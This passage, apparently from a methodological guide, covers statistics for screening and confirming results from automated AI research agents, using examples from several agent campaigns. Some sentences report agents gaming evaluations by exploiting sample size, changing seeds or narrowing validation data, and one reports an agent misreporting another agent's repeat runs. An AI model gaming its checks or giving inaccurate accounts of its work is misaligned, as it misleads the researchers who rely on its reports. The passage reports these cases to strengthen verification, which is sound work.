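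With enough machines, ASHA returns a fully trained candidate within twice the time of a full training run, or within the time of one run if workers can resume from saved models. Running a separate copy of successive halving on each machine would take the time of a full run for every round. In a test with 500 workers, ASHA found good language-model settings in about the time needed to train one model. It was about three times as fast as Google's tuning service, although a bug forced that service to run without early stopping. ASHA's advantage over synchronous halving was largest in the task where training times varied most. Full runs there averaged 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes.

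### Ideas that improve late

All these methods drop ideas that start slowly, even if they would later do well. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) ran successive halving on two groups of five learning algorithms, using more training data in each round. Successive halving nearly always chose the best or second-best algorithm when the learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably when they crossed often. The algorithms were mostly classical ones trained on tabular data, so the result shows that crossing curves can make successive halving less reliable, but not how often this happens with language models.

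*Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) tested predicting the rest of each learning curve as a remedy. The results were competitive, but the predictor needed some fully trained candidates to learn from, and the compute for training them was better used on ordinary successive halving.

For language models, part of the problem is that optimizer rankings can change late in training, when the learning rate falls. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a schedule that avoids this. The main run keeps a constant learning rate, and whenever the operator needs a score, a short branch starts from a saved copy and lowers the rate to finish training. Each stage can then compare finished models while the main run continues. The best constant rate may still depend on how long the full run will be.

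A forced cut can also eliminate one of two candidates that are effectively tied. In *Faynt* (2026), a staged search for training recipes for a video-game player, two finalists differed in loss by only 0.000026 at one stage. The recipe the team chose later got worse, so they restarted both from the beginning, and the other finished slightly ahead. When two candidates are that close, it's safer to keep both.

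### Sending repeats to close contenders

*Racing* makes that a general rule. The operator keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's average and drops a candidate only when its whole interval lies below the leader's. This eliminates clear losers after a few runs and leaves more runs for close contenders. Maron and Moore used an early version in the 1990s to compare models on growing samples of test data.

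*ABC* (2018) compared an interval rule of this type with successive halving for choosing among machine-learning configurations. Both saved about the same amount of time. Relative to running everything in full, the interval rule lost 0.24% of accuracy on average, while successive halving lost 2% on average and 8% in the worst case. *ABC* was testing its own method, but the difference is expected, since successive halving must drop half the candidates even when their results are too close to separate them.

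*Optimal computing budget allocation*, a method from simulation research, starts from a fixed number of runs and asks how to divide them so that the apparent leader is most likely to be the true best. Suppose candidate i is dᵢ behind the leader and has noise sᵢ. After Nᵢ runs, the chance of mistaking it for the best shrinks roughly as e^(−Nᵢdᵢ²/2sᵢ²), if the leader's average is well measured. Extra runs do the most good where this chance is largest, so the best division makes the exponents about equal, which gives

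Nᵢ proportional to (sᵢ/dᵢ)².

The leader needs more runs because it is part of every comparison. If all candidates have the same noise, the leader's number of runs is the square root of the sum of the other candidates' squared run counts. Suppose three rivals are 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations behind. From a total of 150 runs, they get 64, 16 and 4, and the leader gets 66. The operator doesn't know the gaps at first, so the usual procedure is to give every candidate a few runs, estimate the gaps, allocate another batch and repeat.

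Research agents can also divide runs at random, with better odds for promising options. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a probability distribution for the quality of each branch of its search. When the agent gets stuck, it draws one value from each distribution and continues the branch with the highest draw. A branch with few results has a wide distribution, so the agent still tries it occasionally.

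### The best idea or every real improvement

Racing and budget allocation are both methods for finding the single best candidate. That goal makes sense when only one can be used, such as one optimizer for a training run, but not when improvements can be combined, because every real improvement is then worth having. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues list these as separate problems in the research literature: finding the best option, the top few, all those close to the best, or those above a set level.

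Showing that two ideas both beat the baseline can take far less compute than finding out which is better. Suppose their true gains are 1 and 0.9 standard deviations. Ten runs of each are usually enough to show that both beat a well-measured baseline. Finding out which is better means detecting a difference of 0.1, which takes about 2,000 runs of each by the formula given earlier. An operator who can use both ideas has no reason to compare them with each other.

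A method that always returns one winner also returns the wrong number for many batches. If 5% of ideas are real improvements, 44% of batches of 16 contain none, and some contain several. To find every real improvement, the operator should compare each idea with a fixed standard instead of with the other ideas, and give extra runs to ideas whose results are close to that standard.

### Looking at results as they arrive

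Giving extra runs to borderline ideas means checking results before they are complete, and each check is another chance for a useless idea to pass by luck. Suppose the operator runs a useless idea up to ten times, recalculates the average after each run, and accepts the idea the first time it passes the threshold. Even if each threshold is set so that a useless idea would pass 1% of the time at that number of runs, the overall false positive rate is about 4%. With 100 checks it is about 10%, and with no limit on the number of runs, every useless idea eventually passes. In the original running example, about 490 useless ideas reach confirmation at the best threshold, so checking after each of ten runs would let about 21 through instead of 5.

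The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run. Each confirmatory score x contributes the factor e^(x − 0.5) used earlier to update the odds that an idea is real. The operator multiplies these factors together, which is the same as adding up x − 0.5. For a gain δ and noise s, the amount to add is δ(x − δ/2)/s². The rule is then:

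- accept the idea if the product reaches 100, which means the total reaches 4.6
- drop the idea if the product falls to 1/5, which means the total falls to −1.6
- otherwise, run it again.

This is valid because the factor from each new run averages exactly 1 for a useless idea. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise the gambler would average more than the $1 stake. The false positive rate is therefore at most 1%, however often the operator looks. The rule also drops at most 20% of real ideas, by the same argument in reverse.

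The test also saves compute. The operator drops a useless idea after four or five runs on average, while a real improvement takes about nine. If the operator uses this rule instead of the fixed ten runs in the original example, the number of real improvements accepted rises from 73 to roughly 110, and the number of useless ideas accepted does not increase.

These guarantees depend on knowing the noise and the baseline accurately, and on starting the total from zero with fresh runs, excluding the screening result. The operator must also choose δ in advance. If an idea's true gain is less than half of δ, the total tends to drift toward rejection, so finding small gains requires a small δ and many more runs.

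### A staged search for architectures

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a large automated search in stages. Their system, ASI-ARCH, had language models design new versions of linear attention, which uses less compute than the standard mechanism that lets a language model relate words to each other. Before any training, other model calls checked that each design was new and its code was sound. The designs then went through tests at three model sizes.

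| Stage | Designs trained | Model size | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,773 | 20 million parameters | 1 billion | 1,350 beat the baseline |
| Verification | About 150 | 340 million parameters | 1 billion | 105 kept |
| Final validation | 5 | 1.3 billion parameters | 15 billion | All 5 had a higher average than the baseline |

Screening used about 10,000 of the roughly 20,000 GPU hours, or between five and six hours per design. The first filter did little to limit the larger runs because it passed 76% of the designs. The team then chose about 150 of the 1,350 that passed, so the ranking among those designs mattered much more than the filter.

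Other automated searches save compute at different points. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) describes a weekly funnel for chip designs that starts with 10,000 candidates. Reasoning alone cuts them to 2,000 within minutes, and further reviews and simulations cut them to 500, 100, 20 and 5, of which one or two move toward use. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) stopped 54% of its training runs early, after an average of 38% of their allotted compute. It therefore completed 1.35 times as many experiments per hour, a much smaller gain than the middle stage provides in the worked example. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explores ideas with single runs and averages over seeds only for the final comparison.

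The later stages of ASI-ARCH provide some evidence that its gains were real, but also that selection inflated them. The five finalists beat the baseline by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used throughout the search and by 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues interpret the second gain as confirmation that the designs hadn't merely overfitted the original benchmarks, but it was less than half the first, as the winner's curse would predict. The new benchmarks may also have been harder to improve on, and these averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

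## Confirming the winners

The operator adopts the ideas that pass the last test, however many stages come before it. At the best threshold in the running example, about 585 apparent wins reach that test: 91 real improvements and 494 useless ideas. After ten fresh runs per idea, 73 of the real improvements and 5 of the useless ideas pass. These figures hold only if nobody adjusts the idea, the test or the data along the way.

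### Before the first confirmatory run

The operator starts by freezing the recipe, which means saving the code, settings, training data and scoring script as one version. If someone later fixes a bug or adjusts the learning rate, the result is a new recipe, and confirmation starts over.

The operator also writes down the metric, the number of runs and the threshold before seeing any results. Loops that optimize a single score are known to raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data, according to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. The paper's system therefore records a prediction and an outcome for each experiment on a card that nobody can edit afterwards. In drug screening, Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence* recommends considering the follow-up strategy before screening begins. Planning ahead also helps an operator set the screening threshold, because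 the best threshold depends partly on how much compute it takes to confirm an idea.

The plan has to cover retries. If every idea that fails gets a second set of ten runs, a useless idea has two chances to pass, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 2%. An operator who wants to add runs when a result is close should use a test designed for that, such as the sequential test described earlier.

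The replication plan also has to cover runs that go wrong. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* discards a repeat if its best training loss is more than twice that of the original run, in case an overloaded machine slowed it down. This is risky, because a recipe that fails to train on one seed in five would be scored only on the seeds that worked. It's safer to discard a run only when the machine's logs show a fault, and to count every other failure against the recipe.

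### Fresh seeds and untouched data

New seeds remove the luck of one training run, but they can't remove the bias from reusing the same test questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptances. Choosing the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more chances for a false acceptance. Both would happen even with new data in every round. The third cause is reusing the data. Agents propose later candidates in response to earlier scores, so the candidates gradually adapt to those questions.

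Sun and colleagues counted false acceptances in a loop that ran for 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. An acceptance was false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Accepting the top scorer whenever it beat the current program on the same 2,000 examples produced 75 false acceptances over 30 runs, or about 19% of all acceptances. Enlarging the set to 10,000 examples reduced the number only to 71.

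Their remedy, REUSE, tells the language model only which candidate won, if any, and keeps the scores hidden. The proposals can then depend on the test data only through the list of past decisions. After a given number of rounds there are only so many possible lists, and REUSE divides a total error allowance of 5% among all the comparisons they could lead to. If K candidates compete in each round and p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance, the allowance for one comparison in round t is

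0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had the acceptances. With eight candidates, each comparison in the first round gets an allowance of 0.16%. By the third round, after one acceptance, it has fallen to about 0.0005%, so reusing the data soon becomes expensive.

REUSE made no false acceptances in the 30 runs, and its final programs were about as good as the simple rule's (gains of 7.02 and 7.04 points with 2,000 examples), so the simple rule's mistakes evidently did little harm to the final result. Most of the protection against false acceptances came from requiring statistical significance at all. An ordinary 5% test on each candidate, with no correction for reuse, cut false acceptances from 75 to 4, though its final gain with 2,000 examples was a little lower, at 6.45 points.

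An operator with plenty of data can keep confirmation separate from screening by reserving a data set for it and replacing that set from time to time. If data is scarce, the operator should at least tell the automated researchers only whether an idea passed, because detailed scores would let them use the reserved set for more screening.

### Running the baseline alongside

The running example assumes that the operator knows the baseline's average precisely. An average measured months ago may be out of date, because a new software library, a different machine or a revised dataset can change every score. The operator can guard against this by mixing new baseline runs in with the confirmatory runs on the same machines.

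Too few baseline runs would weaken the test. If each idea's ten runs are compared with ten new baseline runs, the noise in the difference is √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45 standard deviations. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate rises to 1.04 standard deviations, and the power falls from 80% to 46%. With 100 baseline runs, the power is 75%. The same 100 runs can serve as the baseline for all 585 apparent wins, adding less than 2% to the 5,850 runs needed to retest them.

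### Reporting the confirmed gain

Once the runs finish, the operator applies the rule and reports the average of the fresh runs, leaving out the screening score. In the running example, real improvements that pass the screen score 1.90 on average in their screening run, almost twice their true gain of 1. Those that also pass confirmation show an average gain of 1.11 over the ten fresh runs.

The confirmatory test also favors ideas that got lucky, which inflates their measured gains, especially when the test has little power. An idea with a true gain of 0.5 would pass only about 22% of the time, and when it did, its average measured gain would be 0.92. If the size of a gain matters, for example because the new recipe is slower and the gain must justify the extra time, the operator can run the accepted ideas again and report only the results of those new runs. Ten more runs for each of the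 78 accepted ideas would use about 8% of the budget.

Accepted ideas also vary widely in how likely they are to be real. Only 6% of them are useless, but an idea that barely passes both tests is about as likely to be useless as real. After a screening score of 1.15, its odds of being real are about 1 to 10, and a confirmatory average of 0.74 multiplies those odds by 10.6, making them roughly even. Publishing the average and the number of runs lets other people see which ideas barely passed.

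### Fresh runs alone or both stages together

Leaving out the screening result seems wasteful, since the operator has already run the screen. Geneticists faced the same choice in two-stage genome studies, where the standard practice was to judge each marker on the second stage alone, as a replication. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol, Scott and colleagues, 2006) showed that analyzing both stages together almost always detects more real associations, even though it requires a stricter threshold. This held even when the effect differed in size between the stages. The paper recommends pooling especially when the first stage includes at least 30% of the people and at least 1% of the markers go on to the second.

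An example shows why pooling works better. Suppose a study tests 300,000 markers on half of the people, then tests the top 1% on the other half. It allows a 5% chance of reporting at least one false marker. One real marker is strong enough that testing everyone in a single stage would find it 80% of the time. The thresholds and signals below are in standard deviations of the test result.

| | Second stage only | Both stages pooled |
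|---|---|---|
| Markers the threshold must allow for | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Threshold | 4.31 | 5.23 |
| Average signal from the real marker | 4.29 | 6.07 |
| Probability of finding it | 47% | 79% |

Using only the second-stage data lowers the threshold by 0.92, because the test has to correct for only 3,000 markers. But it also discards the data from half of the people, which lowers the average signal by 1.78.

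The stricter threshold is essential because the 3,000 markers in the second stage were chosen for their high first-stage results, and pooling the data counts those results again. If the researchers pooled the data but corrected for only those 3,000 markers, they would report about four false markers per study instead of one in every twenty studies.

In the running example, the screen supplied only one of each idea's eleven runs, so there is much less to gain from including it. Averaging eleven runs instead of ten lowers the noise by only 5%. The table shows the results of three versions of the final test on the same 585 apparent wins.

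| Final test | Threshold for the average | Useless apparent wins that pass | Real improvements accepted | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh runs | 0.74 | 1% | 73 | 5 |
| All eleven runs, threshold not corrected | 0.70 | 2.9% | 83 | 14 |
| All eleven runs, threshold corrected | 0.82 | 1% | 74 | 5 |

Uncorrected pooling appears to find ten more real improvements. However, the useless ideas that passed the screen averaged 1.65 on the screening run, which raises their eleven-run average by 0.15, or half a standard deviation. The test's false positive rate is therefore 2.9%, almost three times what the operator intended. Loosening the fresh-only test to the same rate would find 82 real improvements. With the correct threshold, pooling finds only one more real improvement than the fresh-only test does at the intended rate.

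For most research programmes, pooling the screening and confirmation results isn't worth the trouble for one extra improvement. The corrected threshold depends on the exact screening rule and the noise in the screening run, and it will be wrong if an agent ran an idea twice and logged only the better score. Pooling also makes no sense when the screen used a smaller model, because the two stages then measure different gains. Pooling is worth considering when both stages use the same kind of run and a large share of the runs came from screening, as in the fixed-library designs that tested every compound six or seven times.

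Even when pooling is the right analysis, it doesn't replace replication. Thomas and colleagues, in *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, describe the pooled two-stage design as just a cheaper way to make a discovery. Its estimates are still subject to the winner's curse, so an independent study has to confirm that each association exists and measure its size. Splitting one sample in half and requiring significance at level α in each half is a poor substitute because, as they point out, it has less power than a single analysis of the whole sample at level α².

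Thomas and colleagues also separate *exact replication*, in a similar population with similar methods, from *generalization* to other populations and outcomes. Combining the two makes a failure hard to interpret. If an operator's first attempt to confirm an idea uses a new dataset and a larger model, and the gain disappears, the operator can't tell whether the original result was luck or the idea works only in the original setting. Ten fresh runs of the same recipe settle whether it was luck, and the operator can then change one condition at a time.

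### What each kind of repeat can rule out

Running the same program on a fresh seed shows whether the gain came from lucky starting weights or data order, but not whether it came from the idea or the particular program. To test that, an agent has to write a new program from a description of the idea, as in the study of implementation noise by Ning and colleagues.

Neither repeat catches a fault in the measurement. If a bug lets a language model see the text it is supposed to predict, the gain will appear with every seed, and may also appear in every new program that uses the same scoring script. Drug screeners deal with this problem constantly, because many compounds interfere with the test without acting on the disease.

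Rothenaigner and Hadian (2021) describe the usual sequence for choosing hits. The first screen tests each compound at a single concentration. Researchers then test the hits over a range of concentrations and generally discard any whose effect doesn't grow with the dose. An operator can do something similar with ideas whose strength is adjustable, such as an extra term in the loss function. But Rothenaigner and Hadian warn that false hits can also produce convincing dose-response curves, so they also recommend counter-screens, orthogonal tests, and checks that a compound isn't simply harming cells in general.

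A *counter-screen* removes the process of interest and keeps the detection step. *Selective inhibitors of trypanosomal uridylyl transferase RET1* describes a screen for compounds that block the enzyme RET1. The enzyme releases a by-product that later chemical steps turn into light, so a dimmer signal suggested that a compound worked. In the counter-screen, the researchers left out the enzyme's reaction and added the by-product directly. If a compound still dimmed the light by a similar amount, it was probably interfering with the later steps, so they discarded it.

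Such false hits can far outnumber the real ones. *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) examines how every hit worked in a screen of 70,563 molecules against a bacterial enzyme. Of the 1,274 hits, 95% stopped working when the researchers added detergent, which indicated that the molecules had been clumping and disabling the enzyme indiscriminately. Repeating the original test would have confirmed many of them, because the clumps form again under the same conditions. The proportion of false hits varies widely between screens. In *A high-content AlphaScreen™ identifies E6-specific small molecule inhibitors*, a counter-screen removed about half of the initial hits.

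An *orthogonal* test measures the same outcome in a different way. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* recommends one for every hit, suitably distinct from the original test. If the screen fixed a protein to a surface, for example, the second test shouldn't. *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* describes a search for drugs that restore a faulty hormone receptor. Researchers retested 4,809 compounds both ways. Three repeats of the original test confirmed 35% of them, but a test based on a different signal confirmed only 17%. The second test may have missed some real compounds, because its signal stood out less from the background and its cutoff was higher. Failing an orthogonal test is therefore a reason to investigate an idea before dropping it.

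Counter-screens and orthogonal tests can both be applied to training runs. As a counter-screen, the operator can score the old model's saved weights with the new version of the evaluation code. The model hasn't changed, so any gain must come from the scoring. For language models, the operator can also score a long, newly generated file of random bytes. Such a file contains exactly eight bits per byte, so no model can average noticeably less than that unless the answers leak into its input or the score is wrong. For an orthogonal test, someone can write a separate scoring script without looking at the original, or use a different benchmark for the same ability. These checks take very little compute compared with ten training runs, so the operator should do them first.

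Confirming a gain doesn't show that the experiments were necessary to find it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, test this by giving matched agents the same starting information and web content but none of the experimental results. If those agents also reach the finding, the original campaign isn't credited with a discovery. They found no such recoveries in 96 attempts on two real datasets, which puts the chance of one below about 5%. An operator could use the same check to find out whether agents learn anything new from the screening runs.

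### Controlling false discoveries across many confirmations

The false discovery rate of a fixed 1% test depends heavily on the base rate, which the operator rarely knows. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, uses the results to set a threshold that keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen limit.

It uses p-values. The p-value of a confirmation is the probability that a useless idea would do at least as well. Suppose the operator confirms m ideas and accepts all those with a p-value of at most p. Even if all m ideas were useless, only about m·p of them would pass. If k ideas actually pass, the share of useless ones among them is therefore roughly m·p/k at most. To keep this below a limit q, the operator needs

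p ≤ k·q/m.

The procedure is to sort the p-values from lowest to highest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, and accept that idea and every idea ranked before it. The table shows ten confirmations (m = 10) with a limit of 5% (q = 5%), so each rank adds 0.5% to the allowed p-value.

| Rank | Average gain over ten fresh runs | p-value | Allowed p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
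| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Accept |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.4% | 1.0% | Accept |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.2% | 1.5% | Accept |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.2% | 2.0% | Accept |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.4% | 2.5% | Accept |
| 6 | 0.55 | 4.1% | 3.0% | Reject |
| 7 | 0.28 | 19% | 3.5% | Reject |
| 8 | 0.12 | 35% | 4.0% | Reject |
| 9 | −0.06 | 58% | 4.5% | Reject |
| 10 | −0.28 | 81% | 5.0% | Reject |

The fifth idea is the last within its limit, so the operator accepts the top five. The fourth is included even though it misses its own limit, because a cutoff of 2.4% would let through at most about 0.24 useless ideas on average, or 4.8% of the five accepted. The operator would have accepted six ideas by testing each separately at 5%, but only two with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% equally among the ten tests to limit the chance of even one false acceptance.

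In the running example, the procedure would set the cutoff at about 0.6%, and the operator would accept about 68 real improvements and 3 useless ideas. If the base rate were 1% instead of 5%, the cutoff would tighten to about 0.1% without anyone estimating the base rate. The operator would then accept about 10 real improvements and an average of 0.5 useless ideas. A fixed 1% test would have a false discovery rate of about a quarter at that base rate.

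The operator has to include every confirmation in m, even the hopeless ones, and calculate the p-values from fresh runs only. The 5% limit applies to the average over many batches. When all the ideas share one set of baseline runs, an unlucky baseline can make several useless ideas pass together, so the rate in a single batch may be much higher. The procedure also needs a complete batch of results, so an operator who decides on each idea as it arrives needs a version designed for a stream of tests.

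Five false acceptances in a hundred may be tolerable when the ideas are separate, but they are more of a problem when each accepted change becomes the base for the next. A stricter standard may then be worth using, even though it misses some real improvements. The one in REUSE, for example, limits the chance of making any false acceptance in the whole run.

### A re-run filter in practice

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* describes an agent with most of these steps built in. The agent tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft. In one problem, the spacecraft has to reach a target, and the score is its final distance from the target in metres. In the other, it has to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and the score combines the remaining distance with a penalty for entering the zone. Lower scores are better in both problems.

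The agent searches with single runs. When it stops, a separate audit trains the baseline on ten seeds to measure the noise, then retrains the best few configurations on ten fresh seeds. The audit accepts a configuration only if its average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of single-run noise. For docking, the configuration also has to be safe on every seed.

| | Baseline (average ± standard deviation) | Best single run | Accepted configuration on ten fresh seeds | Margin over the baseline |
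|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.094 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0 standard deviations |
| Docking | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2 standard deviations |

In both problems, the configuration with the best single run was replaced after being retrained in the audit. The docking winner had scored 0.33, but it averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so it became the final choice. The original winner would also have passed the two-standard-deviation rule, beating the baseline by about five standard deviations. The switch came from comparing several candidates on fresh seeds, which showed that the winner's first score was lucky.

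The rule suits problems with enormous gains like these, but it would be far too strict for the running example, where each real improvement is one standard deviation. With ten runs of the new recipe and ten of the baseline, only about 1% of those improvements would pass. Because the average of ten runs is much less noisy than a single run, a threshold of 1.04 standard deviations would keep the false positive rate at 1% with the same number of runs.

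To find changes that contribute nothing, the audit then returns one setting at a time to its default, keeps the others fixed and retrains. If the score gets worse by at least one standard deviation of the baseline's noise, the change stays. Otherwise the audit adds a second run and drops the change if the average moved by less than half a standard deviation. Changes that don't matter individually can still matter together, so the audit also retrains the simplified recipe on fresh seeds.

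For docking, more training examples and longer training were the only necessary changes. A recipe with only those two changes still beat the baseline by about five standard deviations, although the wider network had a better average. In the other problem, five of the nine changes mattered individually. Removing the other four together nearly doubled the remaining distance, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so they stayed in the recipe.

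The pruning step measures every change against the baseline's noise, but a tuned recipe can vary far less than the baseline. In the first problem, half a standard deviation of baseline noise is 0.13 metres, which is more than the tuned recipe's remaining error. A setting could therefore double that error and still count as making no difference. This would be easy to fix, because the audit had already trained the accepted recipe on ten seeds. Their standard deviation of 0.007 metres would have been a much better basis for comparison.

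## What automated research campaigns have found on re-running their winners

The spacecraft audit retrained a few finalists from a small problem. Larger campaigns have also re-tested their winners with new seeds, new test data or a bigger model, or by having a person read the code. The share of winners that passed depends heavily on which of these tests a campaign used.

### Eight seeds for every record

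Prime Intellect's study of August 2026 has the strictest statistical rule for accepting a result. The company entered 18 AI models in the small-model training contest described earlier, running 153 campaigns of up to eight days each. Every agent started from a recipe that trains a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 in 3,290 steps, and tried to reach that loss in fewer steps. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600.

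To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds. The average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin of 0.00141. A recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would clear that margin by luck about once in a thousand claims. A one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard errors from the true average, so the margin implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 = 0.0013. The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps under this rule, 40 more than the public leaderboard requires.

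Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in its earlier studies had exploited the sample size to pass the test. But every claim still uses the same eight seeds, so a recipe that happens to suit them keeps its advantage each time the agent refines and resubmits it. The write-up lists the accepted records but not the rejected claims, so it doesn't show what share of claims passed.

In 62 of about 100 campaigns, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate in its instructions. In 42, it also discovered the hardware noise, which let it compare recipes on a shared seed. The campaigns that measured the noise cluster near the top of the results. More capable models may do everything better, so this doesn't prove that measuring the noise helped. But Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested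 them.

The stronger agents added runs gradually. They tried a new idea on one seed, moved to three if the result was borderline, and ran eight only when they expected the claim to pass, based on their own noise estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.0013 between runs, the standard error is 0.00075 for an average of three runs and 0.00046 for an average of eight. A recipe needs a true average of about 3.2782 to pass four times in five, and three runs are usually enough to show whether it is close.

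The comparison between AI models also has a winner's curse. Two campaigns with the same model and software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three campaigns per model and continued only the most promising. If campaign results follow a normal distribution and 54 steps is the average difference, the best of three beats the model's average by about 40 steps. Fable 5's 194-step lead over the runner-up is much larger than that, but many models lower in the table are only 5 to 20 steps apart.

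### What one seed rejects

The weaker agents dropped whole families of ideas after a bad result on one seed. They also discarded small gains that couldn't set a record alone, and treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a useful method, because of its own scaling bugs.

The best design in the running example also drops most ideas after one run, and so loses more than half of the real improvements. That loss is acceptable because there is always another idea to test. In the training contest, as in the drug library, good candidates were scarce. Nearly every model found the same few winning ideas, so an agent that rejected one was unlikely to find an equally good replacement. Rejecting a family of recipes is also a bigger loss than rejecting one recipe, because one bad result is weak evidence about the other ways to implement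 the idea.

An earlier campaign probably made this mistake. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, that worked on the same contest for about two weeks. They used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs, an average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human result of 2,990.

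These agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and dropped it when it did badly. Prime Intellect suspects that some promising ideas were lost this way, and cites the optimizer Soap as a possible example from the first round. By the last round, both agents' best recipes used Soap for part of the network, so the early rejection was probably a mistake, although the later recipes differed in many other ways and borrowed heavily from human entries.

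In the August study, the best agents went back to rejected ideas whenever the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting it had already tuned and set a new record with it. Kimi K3, by contrast, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalization method made them useless. A gain confirmed with one recipe can disappear when other parts of the recipe change.

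### Testing the winners as a bundle

The May campaign used about 5% of its training runs, roughly 500, to prune recipes one component at a time, as in the spacecraft audit. An especially thorough round, which also retuned some settings, improved the record by about 20 steps because several accepted components were harmful. For comparison, the final lead over the human result was 60 steps.

Pruning runs check changes that an agent has already accepted, but they don't show how many runs went to confirming winners on fresh seeds. Two results near 2,950 steps were run on 31 and 8 seeds. If all runs used about the same compute, those 39 runs mean that verification took at least 0.4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since other recipes also had to pass a statistical test.

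Prime Intellect released the logs of all 10,000 runs, so anyone can calculate the share, but a count can miss repeat runs. When the company asked Claude about repeat runs in one round, Claude said Codex had made none. Codex had made several but labelled the seeds differently in its file names.

In the best-known campaign, *autoresearch*, Karpathy re-tested all the winners together. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. He then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the larger model had 24 layers instead of 12 and that its training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

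The larger run is good evidence that the bundle works beyond the model where the agent found it, but it doesn't show how many of the 20 changes are real improvements. If the agent's rule kept 1% of useless changes, about seven of the 20 would be there by luck. As long as those seven did no harm, the larger model would train just as fast with or without them.

The two training times are also single figures, reported without any spread. They measure how long a model takes to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a group of benchmarks called CORE. According to the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, CORE can be noisy and people should report validation loss as well. Testing the 20 changes separately, by removing each in turn and training on ten seeds, would take 200 small runs plus some baseline runs, less than a third of the number the agent used to find them.

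### Five seeds for each winner

*Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of winners that held up on new seeds. Its agent worked on federated learning, in which several hospitals or groups of users train one shared model without pooling their data. The agent ran 11 campaigns, each on a different task, and tried 100 candidates per campaign, running each candidate once. The team then trained each campaign's winner and its baseline on five seeds.

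Nine of the 11 winners kept a clear gain. The two that didn't were from TCGA-BRCA, a breast cancer survival task, and CelebA, which uses photos of celebrities. On CelebA, the winner averaged 0.924 over five seeds, below the baseline's 0.925. The next table shows how far some of the other winning scores fell. Higher scores are better.

| Task and search | Winner's best single run | Winner's five-seed average | Baseline's five-seed average |
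|---|---|---|---|
| IXI (brain scans) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.791 |
| Camelyon16 (tissue slides), main campaign | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.586 |
| Camelyon16, extra search with a fixed architecture | 0.834 | 0.738 | 0.586 |
| TCGA-BRCA | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.807 |

On Camelyon16, the fixed-architecture candidate with the highest single score had a lower five-seed average than the main campaign's winner. Another fixed-architecture candidate averaged 0.794, higher than both. The re-runs therefore changed which recipe looked best. The main campaign's results had suggested that a new architecture was responsible for the gain, but the original architecture with different training settings did better.

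The survival rate was high in large part because the gains were large. On a heart disease task, the winner gained 0.074, about 15 times the noise between seeds. Even the smallest surviving gain, on a task of predicting the next word in Reddit posts, was about four times the noise. Real improvements in the running example are only as large as the noise, so many more of them would fail a five-seed test. The survival rate of nine out of 11 therefore reflects how much room the baselines left for improvement as well as how reliable the agent's search was.

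The five seeds may not all have been new. The team repeated the IXI winner on seeds 42 to 46, and the extra Camelyon16 search had picked its winner on seed 42. If the TCGA-BRCA search also used seed 42, and that seed gave the same score when repeated, the other four seeds averaged about 0.80, below the baseline.

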